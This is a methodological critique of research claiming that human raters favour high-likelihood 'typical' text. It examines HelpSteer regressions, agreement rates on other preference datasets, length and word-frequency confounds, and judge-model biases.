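The regression requires one response in each pair to be rated more helpful than the other. HelpSteer's helpfulness scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so many pairs must be tied. Neither the main text nor the appendix on HelpSteer explains how ties were handled.

The researchers appear to have dropped ties, because both sets of pairs are too small to include them. With up to four responses per prompt, HelpSteer's 37,120 responses can form roughly 50,000 pairs, and the training data include nearly all of these, but the analysis of "all" pairs has only 28,283. Two scores drawn at random from a five-point scale are equal at least a fifth of the time. That would give around 10,000 pairs with equal correctness, and probably many more because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, but only 6,874 matched pairs entered the regression.

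Dropping ties is a normal way to fit this kind of model, but it means the 59% applies only to pairs with different helpfulness scores. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the two responses are equally correct and one leads by one standard deviation in likelihood. If half the pairs are tied on helpfulness (an invented figure, since the real share isn't public), the more probable response has the higher score in about 30 pairs and the lower score in about 20. A tied score doesn't prove that a rater had no preference, however. When NVIDIA later asked people to compare responses directly, they often clearly preferred one of two responses with equal helpfulness scores. The typicality weight could be larger or smaller among tied pairs, and HelpSteer's scores can't show which.

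Later versions of the paper leave the question open. The anonymous version that Zhang and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026 has the same equation, the same 6,874 pairs and the same weights. They later presented the work at ICML 2026, where the abstract still calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive" driver of mode collapse. The reproduction guide for their software covers sections 5 to 8 of the paper, which test their prompting method, but not the HelpSteer regression in section 3.1.

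The regressions also omit variables available from HelpSteer. The matched analysis has likelihood as its only predictor, and the larger one adds only correctness. Neither controls for length, and averaging the likelihood per token doesn't remove raters' preference for long responses. The dataset contains the text of every response and a verbosity score, so adding a length term would take little work.

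The coherence score is a more serious omission. Wang and colleagues automatically measured the coherence of a chatbot's answers using perplexity under a base model, Llama 2 13B, and treated lower perplexity as better coherence. Zhang and colleagues use essentially the same number to measure how typical a response is, and interpret raters' preference for typical responses as a bias. Both interpretations are plausible, since clear and orderly writing is easier to predict as well as more pleasant to read. Rerunning the regression on pairs matched for coherence as well as correctness would show how much of the 0.57 remains.

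## Does the pattern appear in other datasets, and with other raters?

The typicality weight comes from one dataset, HelpSteer. If people generally prefer more probable text, this should also hold for other raters and other kinds of writing. Researchers have compared likelihood with preferences on about ten more datasets, mostly by measuring how often the two agree. Agreement ranges from under 25% to over 90%, but much of that variation has little to do with raters' taste in prose.

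### Four more preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four widely used datasets and computed the agreement rate on each dataset under five base models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's TL;DR dataset contains people's judgements of summaries, and HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of chatbot answers. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference mixes human and machine labels.

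| Base model | TL;DR | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.3% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Average | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |

All 20 rates are above 50%, which is decent evidence that raters tend to prefer the more probable response. Zhang and colleagues write that the rates beat chance by 4 to 12 percentage points, but their chart shows two smaller margins on TL;DR, 2.4 points with the smaller Gemma and 1.6 points with Qwen. With 2,500 pairs, sampling error is about two points either way, so Qwen's 51.6% is compatible with chance.

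They also report that larger models show higher rates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model matches or beats the smaller one on every dataset, though never by more than 3.6 points. But Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, has the highest rates on HelpSteer2 and Skywork. Model family seems to matter about as much as size.

A more serious problem is that these rates don't control for correctness. Most of the datasets lack a separate correctness score, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression with a simple count. (They could have repeated the matched analysis on HelpSteer2, which has correctness scores, but they give only the agreement rate.) Bad responses alone could produce a rate like those in the table. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs, both responses are decent and raters ignore likelihood, so they prefer the more probable one 40 times. In the other 20 pairs,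 one response is muddled and therefore less probable, and raters reject it 18 times. The agreement rate is then 58%.

The appendix also leaves unclear whether "higher likelihood" means the total or the average per token. The HelpSteer regression used the average, so the appendix probably does too. An older set of results shows how much this choice can affect the findings.

### Rates below chance

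In 2024, Chen and colleagues computed the same kind of rate to find out whether preference training makes a model assign higher likelihood to the responses people prefer. For comparison, they included seven base models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, which gives a sampling error of about three points. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the seven base models.

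| Dataset | Source of the preference | Average likelihood | Total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Crowdworkers | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| HH-RLHF, training | Crowdworkers | 52.7–54.4% | 46.3–46.8% |
| Alpaca Farm, without ties | Several human raters per pair | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Reddit votes | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | Reddit votes | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |
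| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic data | 81.5–93.6% | 65.9–78.2% |

People directly judged chatbot answers in Alpaca Farm and in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. With average likelihood, the rates on these datasets are between 50% and 54%, a much weaker pattern than on HelpSteer2. None of the seven models is clearly above chance on the HH-RLHF test data, and they are only slightly above it on the training data.

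When responses are compared by total likelihood, people preferred the less probable one more often than not. This is largely because the preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer text usually has a lower total likelihood. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user signs off by saying they will look up a VPN provider's reviews. The rater preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome," although the short reply's total log-likelihood was 458 nats higher under a Pythia model.

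The Reddit results are stranger because the relation between likelihood and preference changes direction within the dataset. The preferred comment in each pair is the one that was posted later and still has more upvotes. It has the higher average likelihood under the base models about 43% of the time in the test data and about 57% of the time in the training data. Sampling error of three points can't explain such a gap, so the two parts of the dataset must contain different kinds of comments, even though they share a platform and a definition of "preferred". One sample of preference pairs is evidently not enough to establish how people in general respond to probable text.

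No human chose the preferred responses in the synthetic dataset, where the rates are over 90%. The rates are probably that high because one response in many of the pairs is simply worse.

Chen and colleagues also tested UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, but they counted a model as right only if it put all four in the same order as GPT-4. Using average likelihood, the base models did this 2.1% to 2.7% of the time, while random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time (one in 24). A model that agrees with GPT-4 on 59% of pairs, as in the newer results, should also beat random guessing on whole rankings. Ties may explain the low scores, since a model that strictly orders four responses can't match a ranking in which two share a place. We can't infer much about pairs from these figures.

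The low rates on human data may be partly due to old, small models. The newer base models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are better at predicting text, but the experiment also used different datasets, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size to Llama 2 7B, still reached only 54.2% on TL;DR. Of the four datasets here in which people judged summaries or chatbot answers, only HelpSteer2 has rates near 60%. It comes from the same company as HelpSteer, and its raters scored the same attributes. The original estimate may therefore come from the kind of data where the pattern is strongest.

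### Preference training barely changes the ordering

Chen and colleagues' main finding, that preference training changed a model's average-likelihood rate very little, matters for interpreting any study that scores text with a chatbot instead of a base model. On the HH-RLHF test data, the rate was 52.1% for Llama 2 7B and 52.0% for its chat version, which had gone through preference training. On Alpaca Farm, the rates were 53.0% and 53.4%.

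The explanation lies in the DPO loss, the quantity that DPO training reduces on each preference pair. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a lead of c nats of total log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the preferred response first only once the loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

or below, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β is the penalty strength. The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, reversing a lead of 10 nats requires a loss of 0.31 or less, which training can plausibly achieve. Reversing a lead of 100 nats requires a loss below 0.00005, and for the 458 nats of "You're welcome." the required loss is zero for all practical purposes. In their experiments, DPO seldom reversed a ranking that the reference policy had wrong.

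A chatbot's ordering of two fixed responses therefore comes largely from its base model, so chatbot scores are a tolerable but imperfect substitute when a study lacks base-model scores.

### Twenty-five ratings per response

HelpSteer has few prompts for jokes, stories and other open-ended writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings for such prompts in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. A typical one is "Write a metaphor about time." The researchers chose 50 prompts with 15 model-written responses each and had 25 people rate each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5. For each prompt they also formed 10 pairs of responses, and 25 people said which response in each pair they preferred and how strongly.

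Raters disagreed a lot, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. They could still share a preference for more probable text, if it were as weak as the one in HelpSteer. If each person has a 58% chance of choosing the more probable response, 25 people will often split almost evenly, because chance moves the share by about 10 points in either direction. An effect of this size can be detected only over many pairs.

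Jiang and colleagues then compared the average ratings with perplexity under 56 language models. Across all 750 responses, the correlation was about 0.35 for many of the models, including Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (0.345) and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (0.381). They treat a positive correlation as agreement with people, so more probable responses presumably had higher ratings. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings, far more than in the studies of fiction and scientific papers, where correlations were often below 0.1.

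These two models are not base models, and neither are the Mistral, Command R and OLMo 2 models that gave similar figures. Preference training seems to change the ordering of responses little, so base models would probably give broadly similar results. However, the correlations do not directly measure typicality as this literature defines it.

The correlation also pools responses to 50 different prompts. Some prompts lead to predictable responses, and raters may find those responses easier to like. That would produce a correlation across prompts even if raters never favoured the more probable of two responses to the same prompt. The paired judgements avoid this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

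### The drop among responses of similar quality

The correlation became much weaker when Jiang and colleagues looked only at responses of similar quality, and also weaker when they looked at responses on which raters disagreed. In one of their breakdowns, the correlation for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was 0.345 on the full set, 0.169 on one subset, and between −0.14 and 0.05 on the other seven.

Selecting responses with similar ratings would weaken the correlation even if the underlying relation stayed the same. So although likelihood seems to matter least here, the result does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that typicality breaks ties and that likelihood therefore matters most when many answers are equally good.

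Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the ratings to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

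For an original correlation of 0.35, the formula gives the following.

| Remaining spread of ratings (u) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 69% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.04 |

The 69% row corresponds to the strictest filter that Jiang and colleagues used on the individual ratings. They measured the range containing the middle half of the ratings and discarded responses whose ratings fell outside that range by more than k times its width. They varied k from 0.5 to 3. If average ratings follow a bell curve, the strictest setting, k = 0.5, keeps about 82% of responses and reduces the spread to 69% of its original value. The correlation should then fall from 0.35 to about 0.25. At k = 3, the filter discards almost nothing, so the correlation should hardly change.

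If the correlation fell well below 0.25 under this filter, the most likely explanation beyond restricted range would be a minority of very bad responses. A few garbled or irrelevant answers with both low ratings and low likelihood can create much of the correlation, and removing them as outliers would remove that part of it. The original 0.35 would then mostly reflect people's dislike of bad answers, not a preference among good ones. A positive correlation can also turn negative in a small sample, which restricted range alone can't cause. With 100 responses, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so slightly negative values in small subsets mean little.

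A more basic problem with using this result against the tie-breaking claim is that keeping only responses with similar ratings tends to remove the cases where familiarity broke a tie. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but raters give the familiar one an average of 3.8 and the fresh one 3.4 because they like familiar jokes. Familiarity has broken the tie, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and the difference in ratings makes the filter likely to drop the pair. A test of the claim has to select jokes using some other measure of how good they are. HelpSteer's correctness scores at least provide an imperfect version of such a measure, because the outcome there is a different score.

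Jiang and colleagues also had the responses rated by reward models and language-model judges, which are supposed to recognise quality. These systems' scores correlated less with human ratings in the same subsets, so the drop isn't peculiar to likelihood. It mostly reflects how hard it is to predict small or disputed differences in ratings.

So Infinity-Chat neither supports nor refutes the tie-breaking claim, but it does weaken one argument for it. The overall correlation of 0.35 doesn't prove that people prefer conventional answers, because a few bad answers could have produced it.

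### When a language model does the rating

Zhang and colleagues describe their four-dataset result as evidence about human annotators, but half of the 20 rates come from UltraFeedback and Skywork, where machines produced some or all of the labels. The rates for TL;DR and HelpSteer2, which use human judgements, range from 51.6% to 60.8%.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and a language model might favour probable text more than people do. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reported that language-model judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, UltraFeedback overstates how often people would choose the more probable text.

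The agreement rates show no sign of this, averaging 58.8% on UltraFeedback and 58.6% on HelpSteer2. But raters with different tastes could still produce equal rates, because a rate also depends on how far apart the responses are in likelihood. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the gaps on UltraFeedback. It scored the dataset's pairs with fine-tuned models to pick out useful training examples. Under its version of Mistral 7B, 48% of pairs differed by at least one nat per token. If the differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.4, compared with about 0.6 in HelpSteer's matched pairs.

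With gaps that wide, the more probable response would win about 65% of the time under the HelpSteer weight of 0.57, and about 62% under the lower weight of 0.46 from HelpSteer's full set of pairs. On UltraFeedback, it actually won between 57.5% and 60.2% of the time, which fits a weight of roughly a third of a point per nat. By this calculation, GPT-4 rewarded likelihood less than HelpSteer's contractors did.

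The calculation is rough, since a fine-tuned model may spread responses out more than a base model does, and a few extreme pairs would make the bell curve a poor fit. It also compares different responses to different prompts. To find out whether human or machine ratings depend more on likelihood, researchers need to have people and models rate the same responses, then compare their scores at each level of perplexity. Even then, text that is likely under the judging model may be less likely under a separate base model.

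Diwan and colleagues also found that GPT-4's scores for two responses tended to differ more when the responses differed more in average likelihood, regardless of which one was more probable. This doesn't fit well with a model in which likelihood simply adds to the reward, because the more probable response should then win more often as the likelihood gap widens. A wide gap may instead mean that the responses are of different kinds, such as a one-line reply and a full explanation, either of which can be the better answer depending on the prompt.

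### The task and the scoring model

The highest rates for base models outside the synthetic data come from Li's *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026). Li scored 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for testing reward models, by their average log-likelihood under four sizes of Qwen2.5. Each rate has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
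|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

The pairs are the same in every row, so the 11-point rise in the rate for base models must come from the larger models' likelihoods rather than the labels. A model with half a billion parameters already gives high probability to common English phrases. A larger model is better at predicting facts, reasoning and working code, so it should more often give a correct answer a higher probability than a mistaken one. Agreement that grows with model size is therefore partly a sign that likelihood carries information about correctness.

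The differences between tasks fit this explanation. Li found high agreement on the code-related parts of RewardBench and lower agreement on the parts about safety, refusals and adversarial examples. In code, an unusual token is often a bug. Whether a chatbot should refuse depends on the request, and both a refusal and a compliant answer can be ordinary prose.

Instruction tuning raised the rate at every size, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, though the increases for the two smallest models are within the margin of error. The largest model's 4.4-point increase is larger than the change Chen and colleagues found for Llama 2, so using a chatbot's likelihoods in place of a base model's can affect the results. Putting the prompts into Qwen's chat format changed the base models' rates by less than one point, but it raised the rate of the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 72.3% to 77.2%.

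The largest base model agreed with the RewardBench labels 72.6% of the time, even though the preferred response scored only 0.20 nats per token higher on average. If we again assume that the differences follow a bell curve, these figures imply a weight of about 3.5 per nat, roughly six times the HelpSteer estimate. The RewardBench estimate doesn't control for quality, so it doesn't show that the RewardBench labellers favour conventional text six times as strongly. If one program works and the other contains a small error, for example, a small difference in likelihood can accompany a large difference in merit.

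The same concern applies to the original HelpSteer estimate, for which Zhang and colleagues used two very large base models. Such models are good for measuring how well text fits everything people have written, but their likelihoods probably also contain more information than a small model's about whether an answer is right, complete and well reasoned. If HelpSteer's correctness scores miss some of those differences, the regression will attribute their effect on ratings to typicality. An easy check would be to repeat the regression with base models of several sizes from one family. If the weight on typicality grew steadily with model size, that would suggest that raters were rewarding something other than familiar wording.

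## Does average likelihood measure typicality, or length and other things?

The first half of a chatbot's answer has a higher total log-likelihood than the whole answer, because log-probabilities are negative and every extra token lowers the total. (Scoring the marker that ends a text softens this a little, since an abrupt stop is improbable too.) Suppose each token in two answers has a log-probability of −1.5 nats. An answer of 100 tokens then has a log-likelihood of −150 and an answer of 200 tokens has −300, so the shorter one is e^150 times as probable. No reader would find the longer one less conventional by any such factor.

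Raters often favour longer answers, so total and average likelihood can give opposite results on the same judgements, as they did on Alpaca Farm. A researcher who used only one score could conclude that people like probable text or that they dislike it, depending on which one they chose.

Average likelihood is a more sensible measure than total likelihood of how typical a text seems to a reader, but a chatbot's chance of producing a particular answer depends on the total. Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample text from a length-normalised likelihood.

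### Averaging leaves some of the length in

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would remove the effect of length completely if every token had about the same surprisal (negative log-likelihood). But opening tokens usually have higher surprisal, as in the one-word story "Silence". Putting the prompt first helps, though the form of the answer is still uncertain. In this invented example, the first 10 tokens of any answer have a surprisal of 4 nats each, the next 40 have 2 nats each, and every token after that has 1.5. The answers differ only in length.

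| Length in tokens | Total log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood | Length-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | −4.00 | −19.2 |
| 50 | −120 | −2.40 | −20.4 |
| 100 | −195 | −1.95 | −19.8 |
| 200 | −345 | −1.73 | −20.5 |
| 400 | −645 | −1.61 | −22.2 |

The 200-token answer is 225 nats behind the 50-token answer on the total, yet 0.675 nats per token ahead on the average. Its wording is no more conventional. It just has more cheap tokens to dilute the expensive opening. For answers of at least 50 tokens, the arithmetic reduces to

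average cost = 1.5 + 45 / T

where T is the length and 45 nats is the surcharge for the opening.

Suppose raters don't care about likelihood, but they choose the 200-token answer over the 50-token one 60% of the time because it contains more information. The log-odds of that choice are 0.405. A regression with average likelihood as its only predictor would divide 0.405 by the longer answer's lead of 0.675, giving a typicality weight of 0.60, which is close to the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57. With total likelihood as the predictor, the weight would be −0.0018.

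I chose these numbers to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence that length produced the HelpSteer result. HelpSteer's prompts are long, which gives the base model plenty of context before the answer and should make the opening easier to predict. But HelpSteer's raters tended to give wordier answers higher helpfulness scores (correlation 0.26), so any remaining effect of length on the average has probably pushed α up.

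In real text, average likelihood tends to rise with length. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts were more likely to have high perplexity than long ones. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability under Qwen3-4B-Base rose with length in answers from four models, with their reasoning included.

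In the same study, however, methods that select training examples by a model's naturalness scores chose answers averaging about 9,800 tokens over answers averaging about 15,400. The paper attributes this to the length of individual reasoning steps, which had a much stronger influence than total answer length. This is probably because the first token of each step is hard to predict, so having many short steps lowers an answer's average likelihood. The direction of the length effect therefore depends on how the text is organised, and researchers have to measure it in each dataset.

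The last column of the table uses a correction from research on sentence acceptability, which asks how natural a sentence sounds to people. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives the formula, known as PenLP:

PenLP = log P / ((5 + T) / 6)^0.8

Because the exponent is 0.8, the divisor grows more slowly than the length. In the invented example, the 50-token and 200-token answers get almost the same score, but the 400-token answer scores lower. An exponent that works for sentences may not work for whole chatbot answers.

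Removing length from the score makes sense if raters ignore length, which depends on what they are judging. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) cites a finding by Lau, Clark and Lappin that a sentence's acceptability doesn't vary with its length. Raters of helpfulness do consider length, since a longer answer can contain more help. Even for sentences, the correction makes little difference. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), taking token counts into account improved the prediction of people's choices between sentences by an average of 0.95%.

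### Controlling for length

The easiest control is to add the difference in length to the regression:

log-odds that A is preferred = α × Δℓ + γ × Δ(log length)

Here γ accounts for the raters' preference for long or short answers, and α measures the effect of likelihood when the difference in length is held fixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini included a similar log-length term, but they tested whether language models acting as judges prefer predictable stories, so their study doesn't provide an estimate for human raters. In the invented example, the remaining length effect depends on 1/T, so log length would capture most of it but not all, and a careful researcher would try both log length and 1/T.

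Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) kept only human preference pairs with a length ratio of at most 2, so that large differences in length would not distort its tests of other biases. The pairs came from HelpSteer3-Preference, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series. A ratio of 2 is too loose for estimating a typicality weight. The 50-token and 100-token answers in the table would qualify, and they differ by 0.45 nats per token. Answers of 100 and 110 tokens would differ by only 0.04, but matching that tightly would discard many of HelpSteer's 6,874 pairs because its answers vary so much in length.

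None of the estimates by Zhang and colleagues uses controls like these. The 2020 experiment with GPT-2 controlled for length because all its continuations were the same length, so length can't fully explain why ratings rise with likelihood. But its texts varied far more in quality than a chatbot's answers usually do.

A single length term may also be too simple. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on the HH-RLHF conversations and gave them four extra measurements: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The models' score for telling preferred responses from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. They report that the measurements have weak effects individually but influence preferences in combination. For example, raters might like long explanations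 and dislike long refusals, and a single coefficient for length would average the two effects.

### Reversing the length difference

A regression can only adjust for length as it happens to vary in the data, but an experimenter can change it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions about qualities such as depth and precision. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the preference could have been for quality or for length.

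To separate them, the researchers kept each excellent answer and regenerated the weaker one at a greater length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the target length for the new version was 1,400, which reversed the gap without changing its size. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered ones. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

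Yang and colleagues interpret the drop with a simple model. Let L be the advantage associated with being longer and Q the excellent answer's remaining advantage, both in percentage points:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage is therefore associated with length, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. With lengths balanced, the excellent answers would win 57% of the time.

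The researchers note that this isn't necessarily a bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and Claude may have written a better or worse answer when aiming for a higher word count. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. So the experiment shows that changing which answer is longer can reverse lawyers' preferences, but not how much of the change comes from length itself.

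JudgmentBench didn't measure likelihood, so it provides no value of α, but it suggests how far off an estimate that doesn't control for length could be. The advantage associated with length was 13 points, larger than the 9 points associated with a one-standard-deviation lead in likelihood on HelpSteer. Legal memos are very different from HelpSteer's answers, but if HelpSteer's raters care even half as much about length, a modest correlation between length and average likelihood would account for a good part of the HelpSteer estimate.

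In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where it was at least 962 words longer. Perhaps the lawyers noticed which answer was longer but cared little about the size of the gap. If so, a regression term that grows steadily with the length gap would fit their choices poorly, and researchers should also try an indicator for which answer is longer.

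Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, controlled the content of answers more tightly, though they tested reward models and not people. For school mathematics problems, they collected wrong answers averaging 184 words and correct ones averaging 171, then had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the lengths were similar, but it picked the wordy correct answer at a high rate. Several newer reward models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected. Length may therefore lower an estimate of α based on a newer reward model's scores.

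### Rare words and specific details

A text can also have a low likelihood because its subject requires rare words. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. A model will usually assign the Tuvalu sentence a lower probability because the name is rarer.

The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which became popular through the work of Lau, Clark and Lappin. It subtracts the log-probability that each word would have from its overall frequency alone. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses it as a joint control for word frequency, length and probability in context. Adapted to a response y and a prompt x, it is

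SLOR(y | x) = (log P(y | x) − Σ log p_u(y_t)) / T

where p_u(y_t) is how often the token y_t occurs in text generally. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) conditions the score on preceding text in much the same way.

Suppose "France" makes up one in 10,000 words and "Tuvalu" one in 10 million, and that their probabilities in a particular sentence are 0.02 and 0.00002. The log probability of "France" is then 6.9 nats higher. But each name is 200 times as probable in this sentence as it is in general, so each adds ln 200, or 5.3 nats, to the SLOR numerator, and the difference between them disappears.

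In a preference pair, both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share many of their rare words. Two answers about Tuvalu, for example, will both use the name. But a more specific answer can still contain more rare words than the other. The better answer in NVIDIA's chili example was full of names and details, to which a base model assigns low probability. HelpSteer's raters also tended to give higher helpfulness scores to answers with more advanced language. If rare words are more common in answers that people find helpful, they partly mask the raters' preference for typical phrasing and make α too small.

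Whether to correct for word frequency depends on what typicality means. Common words are part of what makes writing feel familiar, so SLOR would remove some of what Zhang and colleagues want to measure. SLOR also isn't reliably better in practice. The 2019 acceptability study found that it did poorly with its models, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that PenLP worked better than SLOR for later models. It is sensible to report α with and without the correction.

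### One meaning, many wordings

A model assigns likelihood to an exact string of tokens, but a reader may respond to what the text means. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to recommending a holiday in Spain, split equally among 40 wordings, and a 10% chance to recommending Portugal, split equally between two wordings. Each Spain reply then has a probability of 1%, and each Portugal reply 5%. A Portugal reply therefore has a log-likelihood 1.6 nats higher, even though Spain is the more typical recommendation.

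Average likelihood would be a poor measure of raters' taste for familiar ideas. Random error in a predictor usually makes regression underestimate its effect, so this problem should pull α towards zero. However, α could go up if the wordings to which a model assigns high probability are also clearer.

*Look It Up* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks, suggests how much word choice can change the score. A watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain tokens, added as the model writes so that software can later recognise the text. It raised the median perplexity of 200-token texts from 4.22 to 9.58, an increase of about 0.8 nats per token. That is more than one standard deviation of the differences in HelpSteer's matched pairs, although the scoring models differ. The paper reports perplexity only because others in the field do, and describes its other measures of quality as more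 reliable.

Differences in content also make likelihood less reliable for detecting ungrammatical sentences. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time when two sentences were nearly identical. When sentences differed in content, the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. Average log-probability and SLOR separated the two groups best, but no version of the score did better than 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two chatbot answers to the same prompt usually differ in more than one respect, so comparing them is more like comparing sentences with different content.

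### Prompt format and repetition

Because a base model only continues text, it may assign a high probability to another quiz question or the rest of a forum post after a bare question. Labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" make a reply more likely. Without them, the opening of every answer is less likely, which lowers the average score of short answers most. If raters favour long answers, a bad format therefore raises α. The one direct test suggests that the effect is small. When Li put RewardBench prompts into a chat format, the base models' agreement rates changed by less than one percentage point. The effect may be different for HelpSteer's long prompts.

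Repetition, which may explain the likelihood trap, probably lowers α. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that repeated passages lowered perplexity without improving the text, and that punctuation could also change the score substantially. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from models with altered internals, and found that incoherent and highly repetitive text could also get a low perplexity.

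Most of HelpSteer's answers scored well for coherence, so few of them can have been this bad. A milder form is common in good answers. Chatbots often begin by restating the question, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the restated tokens have high probability because they have just appeared in the prompt. If raters prefer a full sentence to a bare name, α goes up, though they may prefer it for its politeness or clarity.

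### Typical of people or typical of chatbots?

Average likelihood may partly measure how much a text resembles a chatbot's answer, as well as how typical it is of ordinary human writing. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in 2025, after chatbot answers had begun to spread across the web. If the training data contained many such answers, these base models would give a higher likelihood to text in the style of an assistant, with its orderly paragraphs and offers of further help. Raters who like that style in a chatbot would then appear to like typical writing, and the estimate of α would be higher.

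How much this affects α is unknown. GLM-4.5, the newer model, gives the higher weight on HelpSteer's matched pairs (0.65 against 0.57), but the difference is about one standard error and the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would score the same pairs with a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia, and with a newer model of similar size and ability. If only the newer model produced a substantial α, chatbot text would be a likely cause.

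There is better evidence that chatbots share a style and that this style affects likelihoods. Nik Khah and Bahreini took stories written by two model families and calculated how much more likely each story was under a family's fully trained model than under its base model. The two families' models produced similar results for the same stories, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. Training apparently raises the likelihood of some of the same features in chatbots from different developers, though each family also had features of its own.

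Likelihood can also reveal which model wrote a text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels of language models that judge other models' responses. Judges gave responses from their own model family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for responses from other families. They also favoured their own family's responses, and accounting for likelihood reduced this favouritism by 61%. The paper leaves open whether familiarity causes the favouritism. Fein and colleagues found a related tendency in reward models, which systematically rewarded or penalised responses for resembling a particular model's style.

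UltraFeedback mixes responses from many models. If the better models also write more like the text in recent training data, their responses will be both more probable and more often preferred, and the agreement rate will rise even if raters don't care about typicality. This is less of a problem for HelpSteer than for most datasets, because a single NVIDIA model wrote all of its responses.

### Asking people what is typical

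The most direct check is to ask people how typical a text seems and compare their answers with its likelihood. Research on sentence acceptability comes close to this. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that in the early work, the best model's scores correlated at 0.53 with human acceptability judgements, after corrections for length and word frequency. Current models predict text far better than that one, but the figure helps show how an imperfect stand-in affects the estimate.

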